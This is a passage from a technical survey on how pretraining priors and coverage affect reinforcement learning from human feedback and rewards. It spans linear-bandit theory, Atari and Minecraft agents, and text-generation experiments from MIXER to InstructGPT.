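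No such bound applies to the number of judgements. In the same linear setting, XPO needs at most about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ judgements to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, whatever the coverage. Because the reward depends on only $d$ features, each judgement also gives information about every other response that shares them. In online DPO, every sampled response is judged, so poor coverage increases both the number of responses it must sample and the number of judgements it needs.

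The distinction matters most when people supply the rewards. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, people would need about 1,100 hours to make a million comparisons. A computer can generate a million short responses in far less time, so a success rate of one in a million may be high enough if the algorithm samples widely and shows people only a small selection. Selection would not help a random network in the ten-token example, because the network would never produce the answer.

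The saving in labels also has limits. With 1,000 features, $d^2$ is a million, so the guarantee is useful only if few features matter or if the good response is much rarer than one in a million. The theorems show that poor coverage need not, in principle, increase the number of labels, but they do not explain why 5,000 comparisons were enough for GPT-2.

### Choosing what to show the judge

SpannerSampling, the algorithm Foster and colleagues propose, makes this selection explicit. For each prompt, it draws many pairs of responses from the base model and computes how their features differ. It requests rewards for a pair only if the difference points in a direction that earlier pairs left uncertain. The required precision and $d$ limit the number of such pairs, however many samples the algorithm draws.

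The algorithm then fits a linear reward model to the judgements and uses it to reweight the base model. To produce one response, it draws candidates from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward relative to a second response from the base model. Where the features are still too uncertain, it sets $\hat r$ to zero, which prevents an unreliable estimate from having a large effect on which responses are accepted. It has the accepted response judged, refits the reward model, and repeats.

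This reaches the optimum with a number of judgements that does not depend on coverage and a number of samples polynomial in $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. The proved limit on samples can still be very large, because it includes $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ multiplied by the square of the number of judgements. If $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is a million and there are 5,000 judgements, that product is already more than $10^{13}$. The final policy is still the base model with a filter on top, so each answer can take on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ further samples to produce.

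XPO has no such filter and explores only with trained policies. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with this restriction can both use few judgements and run in polynomial time, even if the running time is allowed to grow with $e^{1/\beta}$. The proof relies on a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. XPO may therefore have to solve an intractable optimisation problem to use so few judgements, although ordinary gradient descent may still do well on less contrived tasks.

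Exploring one token at a time can reduce the amount of sampling needed. If the base model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.25, an optimal policy that always gives that answer raises its probability about a million times, but raises each token's probability only four times. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm for which the amount of sampling depends on the per-token factor. The algorithm can restart from any partial response, and it assumes that the value of a partial response is a linear function of known features. This assumption lets it use judgements of complete responses to identify promising beginnings.

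### Comparisons against a weak opponent

A further problem with human comparisons, which numerical rewards don't share, is that they barely distinguish between two responses that both win almost every time. Under the formula used to train reward models, a response that scores 10 points above its opponent loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one that scores 12 points above loses about once in 163,000. Finding out which of the two is better therefore takes a very large number of comparisons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this as the reason that the number of comparisons in earlier guarantees, including XPO's, grows exponentially with the range of the reward. XPO makes such lopsided comparisons likely once the policy has improved, because it draws one response of each pair from the reference model.

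SE-POPO trains the policy in intervals. In each interval, the policy learns to beat a fixed opponent, then becomes the opponent for the next. Even against a weak opponent, an interval improves the reward by at least a constant amount, so about $R_{\max}$ intervals are enough to produce an opponent close to the optimum. Like XPO, SE-POPO has an exploration bonus, but its bonus favors optimistic estimates of the policy's chance of beating the current opponent rather than of the reward.

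The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to $R_{\max}^7$. This settles a question that Xie and colleagues had left open, although, ignoring constants, $R^7$ is smaller than $e^R$ only when $R$ exceeds about 21. The guarantee also assumes that the best policy's average divergence from the reference model is bounded. That condition is mild for rare responses, because a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response has a divergence of only 13.8.

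The SE-POPO experiments trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human judges. On held-out prompts, the win rate was 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. On a public benchmark with a different judge, the win rates were further apart, at 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%. SE-POPO and XPO also wrote slightly longer answers than DPO, which the researchers attribute to the bonus. These small gains are little evidence about rare responses, because they come from ordinary chat prompts that the starting model already answers acceptably.

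Another comparison in the same paper supports the argument about opponents. When one response in each pair always came from the initial model, DPO's win rate against that model still reached 89%, close to the 91% when both responses came from the current policy. However, the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds.

### When the cost grows exponentially with length

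*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified form of the policy-gradient methods that developers use. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which consists of $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ options. The model is again linear in fixed features. Some setting of its weights gives each correct token a higher score than the other options by a margin $\gamma$, provided that the preceding tokens are correct. The reward is 1 for the complete correct response and 0 for anything else.

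Suppose that the base model gives the correct response with probability at least $\alpha$. A version of policy gradient then reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ on such prompts with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm first tries the current policy. If that answer is wrong, it samples from a mixture of the base model and random guessing until it finds the right one or reaches a limit, and then makes the right answer more likely. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ reflects how many prompts the model has to learn from before its weights work on new ones. The factor $1/\alpha$ is the familiar cost of waiting for a success.

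Success rates differ between prompts, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu summarise a base model by its likelihood quantile. For a target error $\varepsilon$, this is the success rate that all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts exceed. If 95% of prompts have a success rate above 0.001, the quantile at 5% is at least 0.001, and reaching a 5% error takes at most about $1{,}000/\gamma^2$ queries. The number of queries therefore depends on the hardest prompts that still have to be solved, and a high average success rate does not reduce it.

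If the base model does no better than random guessing on those prompts, the quantile falls to $k^{-N}$ and the number of queries can rise to $k^N$, or about $10^{47}$ in the ten-token example. A matching lower bound shows that no other learner with the same base model and the same all-or-nothing reward can do much better in the worst case. Weight sharing cannot improve this worst case, because the theorem has to cover tasks in which the hard prompts have nothing useful in common with the easy ones.

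Better pretraining does not improve this worst case either. A supervised learner with $n$ examples reaches an error of about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$. For errors well below that level, there are tasks on which any pretrained linear model of this kind still has a quantile of at most $k^{-N}$. In such tasks, the base model either is already good enough or gives almost no correct responses for reinforcement learning to learn from on the remaining prompts. Real base models have many prompts with success rates between these extremes, and the $1/\alpha$ result is useful for those prompts.

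With process rewards, the number of queries no longer grows exponentially with the length of the response. A checker reports after each token whether the response so far is correct, so the learner can find the correct first token, keep it, and move on to the next. In the worst case, this takes about $Nk/\gamma^2$ queries, plus a term for the target error. If the base model gives each correct token a probability of 0.25, the factor $k$ becomes about 4, and the ten-token answer takes around $40/\gamma^2$ queries, compared with about $10^6/\gamma^2$ for outcome rewards. The checker has to be perfect, and it has to recognise a correct beginning before the answer is complete. In a small synthetic experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, only process rewards improved performance on the prompts that the base model almost never answered correctly.

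One experiment tested for the same barrier in Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, by sampling 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, both the base model and its post-trained version had an estimated success rate of zero. But a model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so this test cannot distinguish a rare correct answer from one that is practically unreachable.

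Human comparisons fall between the two kinds of reward. They can give credit for partial progress, unlike the all-or-nothing rewards that the lower bound assumes, but the learner still has to work out which tokens led to the preference.

### Where coverage comes from

These results take the base model's coverage as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why next-token training should produce it. They measure how often the model badly underrates a response from the training distribution $\pi_D$:

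$$\mathrm{Cov}_M=P_{y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge M\right].$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. A small value means that few responses of the kind in the training data are $M$ or more times rarer under $\hat\pi$ than in that data. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a small value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$M$ sampling, which draws about $M$ responses and keeps the best, to succeed.

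Bounds based on average loss, the usual measure of pretraining, are much more pessimistic because small errors in each token's probability add up over a long response. If the divergence from the training distribution is 0.01 per token, it is 10 for a response of 1,000 tokens. The standard bound would then require about $e^{100}$ samples to keep the failure rate below 10%, even though the model may work well in practice.

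The paper proves a bound on coverage that avoids this dependence on length. If a model gives a training response a probability $M$ times lower than the true distribution does, its log-likelihood on that response is lower by $\log M$. A model that did this often would fit the data worse than the true distribution, so it could not be the best-fitting model. Next-token training therefore discourages near-zero probabilities for responses like those in the data, even though it uses no reward. The proof does not fully carry over to plain gradient descent, where length can still matter unless training also rescales the gradients.

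A biased coin illustrates the difference between loss and coverage. If the chance of heads is one in a million and a model is fit to 100,000 tosses, the data will most likely contain no heads. The best-fitting model then gives heads a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite, but it fails to cover only the tosses that land heads, on average one in a million.

The same example shows that a model can cover a corpus well as a whole and still lose a behaviour that appears in it only once or twice. The theorem guarantees nothing about behaviour that the corpus lacks. Lower loss also does not guarantee better coverage. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the divergence kept improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best one to sample from.

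### Amplifying rare demonstrations

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) analyse a case in which few of the training examples use a good method. The task is to multiply $d$ numbers, each either 1 or −1, which is equivalent to finding the parity of $d$ bits. A fraction $p$ of the examples show every intermediate product before the answer, and the rest show only the answer.

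A model can easily learn the long version, where each step multiplies two numbers. Learning to produce the answer in one step is believed to take exponentially many examples. After pretraining, the model therefore writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, which is right half the time. If training then keeps only the correct responses and fits the model to them, the share of long solutions changes from $p$ to

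$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This doubles the odds of a long solution in every round. Starting from 5%, the share of long solutions becomes 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46%. Until the share passes one third, stopping after one token is more likely than continuing, so a model that always picks its most likely next token only guesses the answer and appears unable to do the task. After that, it writes out the whole solution.

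Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a linear model needs only about $\log((1-p)/p)$ such rounds, or 19 when $p$ is one in a million. But each round needs enough samples to include some long solutions, so the total number of samples still grows as long solutions become rarer. That total remains polynomial in $d$ as long as $p$ does not shrink exponentially with $d$.

In this example the method is rare but the reward is common, since a blind guess earns it half the time. The policy therefore gets a strong signal from the start, and the long solutions spread because they succeed twice as often as the guesses. If guesses succeeded with probability $s$, the odds of a long solution would grow by a factor of $1/s$ per round, so rare methods spread faster on tasks where guessing seldom works. On those tasks, however, the learner would also have fewer successes to learn from.

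The same pattern appeared in small transformers trained from scratch on 50 bits, with long solutions in a quarter of the data. With next-token training alone, accuracy was still near 50% after more than ten million examples. Reinforcement learning from a late enough checkpoint raised it to 100% within a few dozen rounds. Starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes failed, even though the responses grew longer, presumably because the model had not yet learned to carry out the long method correctly. In this setting, pretraining has to teach the model to use the long method correctly, as well as give it some chance of trying it.

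### From these models to real networks

The theorems of Foster and colleagues and of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume fixed features. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning a large network resembles training with fixed features, but a network's features can change during training. If they do, training on easy prompts could help or hurt performance on harder ones in ways that the linear models leave out.

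Their lower bounds also describe the worst task that fits the assumptions. They prove that no method can guarantee success on every such task, but progress may still be easy on the tasks people care about. In writing or conversation, the reward rarely depends on one hidden response with no clue in the responses around it.

Assuming a single correct response also makes success look rarer than it often is. *The Coverage Principle* accounts for this in reasoning tasks, where a model needs to cover the right answer but not any particular chain of reasoning that leads to it. Chen, Huang and colleagues also note that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unknown, since their proof that coverage is necessary applies to best-of-$M$ sampling.

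For human feedback, the most doubtful assumption may be that the learned reward is accurate far from the examples people have judged. In the linear models, judgements of ordinary responses determine the weights that also score the rare one. A neural reward model has no such guarantee, and sampling more responses would not correct its mistakes unless a person judged some of the new ones.

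## Game-playing agents trained with and without demonstrations

In games and simulated robotics, researchers can give the same feedback to a policy that starts from random weights and to one that starts from human demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that human feedback can work without a prior. Besides simulated robots, they trained agents from scratch on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In each comparison, a contractor took three to five seconds to choose between two clips, each one to two seconds long.

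Most of these agents improved a great deal. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 comparisons from a program that used the hidden score matched, or nearly matched, agents trained on the score itself. In Space Invaders, they never matched the score-trained agents, but they often cleared the first level. The Q\*bert agent trained with human judges did not learn to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

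### Tasks within reach of random behaviour

Random behaviour in these tasks already varies in quality. For example, contractors judging the one-legged robot had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved to the right, and to break ties by the height of the centre. Two clips of random movement rarely tie on both criteria.

An agent can also score points in several of the Atari games by playing randomly. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists reference scores for random play of 364 points in BeamRider, 164 in Q\*bert and 148 in Space Invaders, but zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

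Christiano and colleagues' method relied on this variation from the start. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and the first 500 in each Atari game, used clips from an untrained network. But when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies. The early clips showed too little skilled play for the reward model to learn the whole goal.

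### Nine Atari games with expert demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games and added three that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They ran each agent for 50 million steps in one of four setups. The first agent only imitated an expert, the second learned only from comparisons, and the third did both. The fourth did both and also received automatic comparisons, which always ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent's early play. They varied the number of requested comparisons from 1,133 to 6,800, and a program made most of these using the game's score.

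For Montezuma's Revenge, an expert game tester recorded only five episodes as demonstrations, about 20 minutes of play. The agent first trained on these recordings alone. It then kept them in memory for the rest of training, with an extra loss term that favoured the expert's actions in the situations the expert had met.

Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but they did well once they had demonstrations. With both demonstrations and automatic comparisons, they scored about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. A similar agent with the same demonstrations and the true score at every step reached 4,640 and 42,500. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons did better than agents with all 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was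 enough to improve performance significantly. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

Two games went against this pattern. In Enduro, demonstrations lowered scores because the expert played poorly. The recordings averaged 641 points, while agents trained on comparisons alone reached about 1,600. In Private Eye, an agent that only imitated the expert did better than one that also learned from comparisons, unless the automatic comparisons were included. Points are so rare in this game that many pairs of clips end in a tie, so the reward model probably had too little to learn from and pulled the policy away from good play. In most of the remaining games, demonstrations made no significant difference.

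Ibarz and colleagues blame both the poor coverage from random exploration and the comparisons themselves, which supply only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the upper limit is 750 bits. In an hour of play at 15 decisions a second, an expert demonstrates 54,000 actions.

The results suggest that coverage was the main obstacle in the hard games. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye regardless of the number of comparisons, and additional comparisons did not help in Hero. With demonstrations, agents in all three games improved as the number of comparisons grew. If agents had lacked only information, more comparisons should have helped even without demonstrations.

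Human judges could make up for poor coverage by rewarding promising attempts, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' Enduro experiment. Ibarz and colleagues found that their contractors often made exploration worse when they tried this. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise deaths, and the agent became passive. Labelling errors of 5% to 10% did further harm in that game. These runs included demonstrations, so human guidance could spoil exploration even when the agent had a good start.

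In some games, the demonstrations also remained useful after the start of training. When the researchers gradually removed the loss term that favoured the expert's actions, scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but rose in Enduro.

### Learning Minecraft from online video

Expert recordings that include every key press are scarce, but people have posted many videos of themselves playing games. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used about 70,000 hours of such video to pretrain an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Because the videos do not record key presses, the researchers paid contractors to play with recording software and trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This network labelled the online videos, and a second network learned from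 them to predict a player's next action from past frames alone, much as a language model learns to predict the next token.

The agents used a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second, which makes random exploration nearly hopeless. To collect one log from a tree in front of it, an agent must press the attack button for 60 actions in a row. A policy that presses it at random half the time would succeed about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

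The agents had to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a proficient player more than twenty. A program rewarded them in stages, giving an eighth of a point for each log, one point for a crafting table, four for an iron pickaxe and eight for a diamond pickaxe. No human judged the agents' play. Each run took about six days on 80 GPUs and tens of thousands of CPUs, and collected up to 16.8 billion frames.

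| Starting point | Total reward | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | A few sticks, and no reliable supply of logs |
| Video pretraining | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Video pretraining and a supervised stage on early-game videos | 25 | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, without a KL penalty | Low | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

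Human players given the same goal and ten minutes found diamonds in 15% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12%.

The second agent could collect iron ore and build a furnace, but it never learned to smelt the ore into an ingot. Baker and colleagues think the pretrained model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had all the materials. Neither a lack of examples nor a small reward explains the failure, since the pretraining videos included players smelting iron and an ingot earned a larger reward than a crafting table.

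The supervised stage that got past this obstacle used a subset of the same videos, chosen with search phrases such as "let's play episode 1". Before reinforcement learning, this stage had produced no visible new skills, but the agent did more of what it could already do, collecting 4.3 times as many logs and making 2.5 times as many crafting tables. Reinforcement learning got much further after this change in how often the agent performed familiar actions.

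A model that succeeds more often at the first steps can still do worse at later ones. Baker and colleagues also used supervised learning to fine-tune a model on recordings of contractors building houses. This multiplied the number of crafting tables it made by 213 and taught it to make stone tools. In preliminary runs, this model improved faster at first under reinforcement learning, but the model trained on early-game videos overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed more signs of smelting iron. Training on such a narrow activity may have made the house-building model less likely to take actions that matter later in the game.

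The KL penalty preserved such actions. Without it, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only the four items it could already make before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues argue that while the policy practised chopping wood, it forgot skills that had not yet earned a reward. The penalty kept those skills available until the agent had the materials to use them. It also replaced the usual bonus for random actions, so when the reward did not favour any action, the agent tended to act like a human player. The researchers gradually reduced the penalty so that the reward had more influence on the policy.

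Each condition had only one run, and the run without the penalty used a lower learning rate, the best of five tried. Even so, the gap between four basic items and a diamond pickaxe is too large for a small difference in tuning to explain.

### Priors over behaviour and over representations

Unlike a random network, a pretrained one may already tend to act sensibly, which is a prior over behaviour. It may also have internal features that pick out trees, tools or enemies in an image, which is a prior over representations. These features can help a policy learn faster once it finds a reward, but do not by themselves make it more likely to find one. Baker and colleagues likewise argue that training a network only to predict or compare video frames gives it representations, while training it to predict actions also teaches it to explore.

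The comparison between random and pretrained weights changes both the network's features and its behaviour. The run without a KL penalty is better evidence that behaviour matters, because it started from the same network as the best run and still stalled. This evidence is not conclusive, since training without the penalty could have damaged the features as well as the behaviour.

The Atari experiments support the same conclusion. Ibarz and colleagues tried building their reward model on image-recognition layers pretrained on ordinary photographs, and saw slight gains in a few games. Twenty minutes of demonstrations helped far more in the hard games. However, this was a weak test of what good representations could do, because the photographs look nothing like Atari games and the pretrained layers were in the reward model, not the policy.

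*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that combines both priors. Dreamer 4 first learns a world model, a network that predicts how the game will look after each action. It then learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards. Finally, the policy practises inside the world model, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitating policy. This last stage updates only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future reward, while the network's representations stay fixed.

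Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play, without practising in the real game. The task required more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in sequence. Dreamer 4 used a hundredth as much data as the VPT agent trained only by imitation, and did substantially better. Its world model could learn much of what it knew from video without recorded actions, and needed only a small amount of video with them. The policy still began by imitating people, so this success does not show that good representations can replace a prior over behaviour.

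Language-model pretraining supplies both kinds of prior together. The same weights that recognise a cheerful sentence also give some probability to writing one.

### Later successes from scratch

DreamerV3 showed that an agent can obtain Minecraft diamonds without human data, although training from random weights had failed in VPT. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that it did so from scratch, without demonstrations or a curriculum of easier tasks. In the 2023 version of the work, all ten runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and each took about nine days on a single graphics processor. Diamonds were still rare at the end of training, appearing in 0.4% of episodes.

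DreamerV3 also learns a world model, but from its own play. It uses this model to practise on imagined sequences of actions, so it can learn more from each real step. Performance fell sharply across a set of test tasks when the researchers stopped reconstructing the game's images from shaping the network's representations. Much of what the system learned therefore came from predicting its surroundings, which it can do before it earns any reward.

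The game was also much easier to explore than the one Baker and colleagues used. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging objects in a menu with a mouse, and the researchers eased the requirement to hold down a key while breaking blocks. A program gave one point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. With these changes, even PPO, a standard algorithm without a world model, averaged 5.1 points from scratch. In VPT, the agent that started from random weights could not reliably collect logs, the first milestone. Most of that contrast must therefore come from the interface rather than the world model. DreamerV3's controls already included some of what the VPT agent had to learn from people.

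DreamerV3 also made progress from scratch in the two Atari games where learning from comparisons alone had failed. Hafner and colleagues report scores of 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge and 26,432 in Private Eye, after the same amount of play as Ibarz and colleagues' agents. DreamerV3 received the true score at every step but still scored lower than the agents that had learned from demonstrations and a few thousand comparisons.

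Craftax is a turn-based game of survival and dungeon exploration. It runs on the same kind of chip as the neural network, which makes it very fast to simulate, so an agent can gather a lot of experience quickly. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a network of only 14 million parameters from scratch with PPO, a standard algorithm. After 20 billion steps, it earned 71% of the maximum possible reward and reached the sixth level of the dungeon.

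Cornelisse also tested an untrained network with random weights. In 1,000 episodes, it reached only 14 of the game's 67 rewarded achievements. It often made a wooden pickaxe, placed a stone in about 1% of episodes, and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. Once the policy performs the easy achievements reliably, it can reach some of the harder ones. It therefore did not have to find the later achievements from its starting point, where their success rate was negligible.

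VPT's failed run from random weights had a similar budget of up to 16.8 billion frames. More experience alone would probably not have helped, because random behaviour could not reach even the first reward often enough for the agent to learn from it. Staged rewards helped the Craftax agent because random behaviour could reach the lowest stages often enough.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots without any reward. Each robot was given a target state, such as a position in a maze, and learned to predict which states its actions would lead to. Even attempts that missed the target provided useful training data, because they showed where the robot's actions led. Networks with 64 layers, instead of the usual four, did 2 to 5 times better at moving objects with a robot arm, and more than 50 times better on some tasks with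 a humanoid robot. In one maze, a humanoid with a 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall.

A further experiment separated the effect of a more powerful network from that of better data. One network collected all the experience, while a deep and a shallow network learned from it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and explored poorly. A more capable network could not make up for situations missing from its data. But the deep collector had also started from scratch, so pretraining is not the only way to get good coverage.

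This method only works for goals that a program can describe as a state of the simulator, such as standing at a certain point in a maze. It can't be used for a goal like writing a helpful answer.

### Why people could not supply these rewards

The agents that succeeded at hard games from scratch all relied on signals that a computer could provide at every step. If people had to judge all 20 billion steps of the Craftax run in pairs of 25-step clips, they would have to make 400 million comparisons. At 750 comparisons an hour, training that one small network would take about 530,000 hours of judging and cost nearly $4 million at the US minimum wage. DreamerV3's 100 million steps in Minecraft would still require two million comparisons, or about 2,700 hours.

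Even with a reward model, people would have to see clips of the rare events. A random Craftax agent enters the dungeon in 0.4% of episodes. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, about one clip in 10,000 would show this. The largest set of comparisons that Ibarz and colleagues used, 6,800 pairs of clips, would include one or two such clips. By contrast, a program that checks every step would reward the event each time it happened.

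Better clip selection could help, if the method could detect an unusual event before anyone had said that it mattered. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which several reward models disagreed, but this sometimes did worse than choosing at random. Demonstrations are a more direct solution, because the recordings already contain the rare events. From the first 500 pairs of agent clips, Ibarz and colleagues automatically generated another 1,000 pairs comparing the agent's play with the expert's, without any extra human judgements.

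## Training runs on text, from machine translation to reasoning models

Researchers who trained networks to write text faced the problem of rare reward well before chatbots existed. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to write headlines, translate German talks into English and caption photographs. They wanted to correct two faults of next-word training. The network always sees the correct preceding words during training, but in use it continues from its own, so one early mistake can lead to more. Each word is also scored separately in training, whereas researchers judged whole outputs with scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases an output shares with a human-written reference. In reinforcement learning, the network trains on its own output, and the score can serve as the reward.

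REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, never converged in a reasonable time from random starting weights, because random output rarely earned a reward. In the headline task, the reward was the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appeared in the output, and the vocabulary held 6,828 words. If the output and the reference are both ten words long, random words earn any reward only about once in 575,000 attempts. The training set had about 179,000 headlines, so a random policy that wrote one headline per example would need about three passes through the set, on average, to match a single pair of words.

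Ranzato and colleagues' solution, MIXER, starts with ordinary next-word training on the references. On one of their datasets, a network was about as uncertain after this training as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words at each step, compared with about 10,000 for a random network. Reinforcement learning then takes over gradually from the end of the sentence. At first, the network writes only the last two or three words itself and is trained on them with reinforcement learning, while next-word prediction still trains it on the rest. The self-written part grows by two or three words at a time until it covers the whole sentence.

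MIXER scored 16.2 on headlines, compared with 13.0 for next-word training alone, 20.7 compared with 17.7 on translation, and 29.2 compared with 27.8 on captions. When the two kinds of training were mixed without the gradual schedule, the model did not start learning.

These networks had no general pretraining on text. The supervised stage used the same examples as reinforcement learning and supplied nearly all of the prior. A program calculated the reward from the references, so a poor reward model cannot explain why training from random weights failed.

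### A dispute over translation

Later work questioned how much reinforcement learning added after supervised training. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to continue training a German-English translation network, with BLEU as the reward. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, it rose to 30.72.

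A constant reward can still change the policy. Each update makes the sampled words more likely, and the network mostly samples words that already have high probability. These changes would cancel out over infinitely many samples, but over a few they tend to raise the probability of the words that were already most likely. Choshen and colleagues suspect that this effect, rather than anything the network learned from the reward, explains the gain.

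They also simulated the choice of a single word, starting from a trained translation network's probabilities. The reward was 2 for the best word, 1 for the ten words the network initially ranked highest, and 0 for all others. If the best word started in second place, reinforcement learning moved it to first. If it started third or fourth, it did not reach first place within 100,000 updates. If it started lower, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, which is roughly the length of a real run. When the real network's first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

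The simulation made learning easier in some ways, since its reward had no noise and its learning rate was high. But it left out weight sharing, which can let progress on one sentence help with another. It also had no negative rewards, so a mediocre word still became more likely whenever the policy sampled it.

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) found larger effects when the network had more to learn. Reinforcement learning on a collection of translated talks added only about half a point when supervised training had already covered that collection, but raised the score from 20.4 to 24.9 when supervised training had used a different one. A variant that sampled five translations of each sentence and compared them with one another reached 27.1. Using the constant reward instead lowered the score at the usual learning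 rate and added only 0.09 points at a smaller one.

Negative rewards accounted for part of the improvement, and subtracting the average reward added almost two points. Extra randomness in sampling was less useful. It helped move some correct words up from the lowest ranks on the familiar dataset, but it reduced the gain on the unfamiliar one, where sampling with less randomness than usual worked better.

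These results show that the reward has an effect, but Kiegeland and Kreutzer still expect all their methods to fail if training starts from random weights, because a random policy would never sample a translation with a reward above zero. Supervised training on the new collection's reference translations scored 29.4, higher than any of their methods. Reinforcement learning was useful mainly when someone could score translations but had no references to imitate.

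### Human feedback from GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Between 2019 and 2022, three OpenAI projects replaced these automatic scores with human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues did this first with GPT-2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models and added a supervised stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests and introduced InstructGPT. The models are long out of date, but the reports describe their starting points in detail.

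| Project | Base model | Demonstrations | Human judgements | Starting point of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, 2019 | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | None of the target style | 5,000 choices among four texts | GPT-2 after further training on books |
| Summaries, 2019 | The same | None in the main runs | 60,000 choices among four texts | GPT-2 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | GPT-3 type, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | About 117,000 | 64,832 comparisons of two | Supervised model |
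| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3, 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | About 13,000 | Rankings of four to nine responses to 33,000 prompts | Supervised model |

In every project, the reward model also began as a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of token probabilities. In 2019 it started from the same model as the policy, and in the later projects it started from a supervised model. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts are about a third of the round figure Lambert gives when describing the recipe, but a ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons.

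In the style runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty to hold the policy's average divergence from its starting model at 10 for positive sentiment and 6 for physical description. A filter that kept only one in 22,000 of the starting model's continuations would produce a divergence of 10. Spread over 24 tokens, that change makes each chosen token only about 1.5 times as likely, on average, as under the starting model. The policy could get there without first sampling such a rare continuation, because the reward model could score every small improvement along the way.

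The 5,000 comparisons covered only continuations from the starting model. Runs that also collected judgements on the improving policy did no better. Ordinary GPT-2 continuations presumably varied enough in mood for the reward model to learn what people wanted. In the summarising task, judges also had to weigh accuracy, and they preferred the policy trained with continued collection of judgements about 65% of the time.

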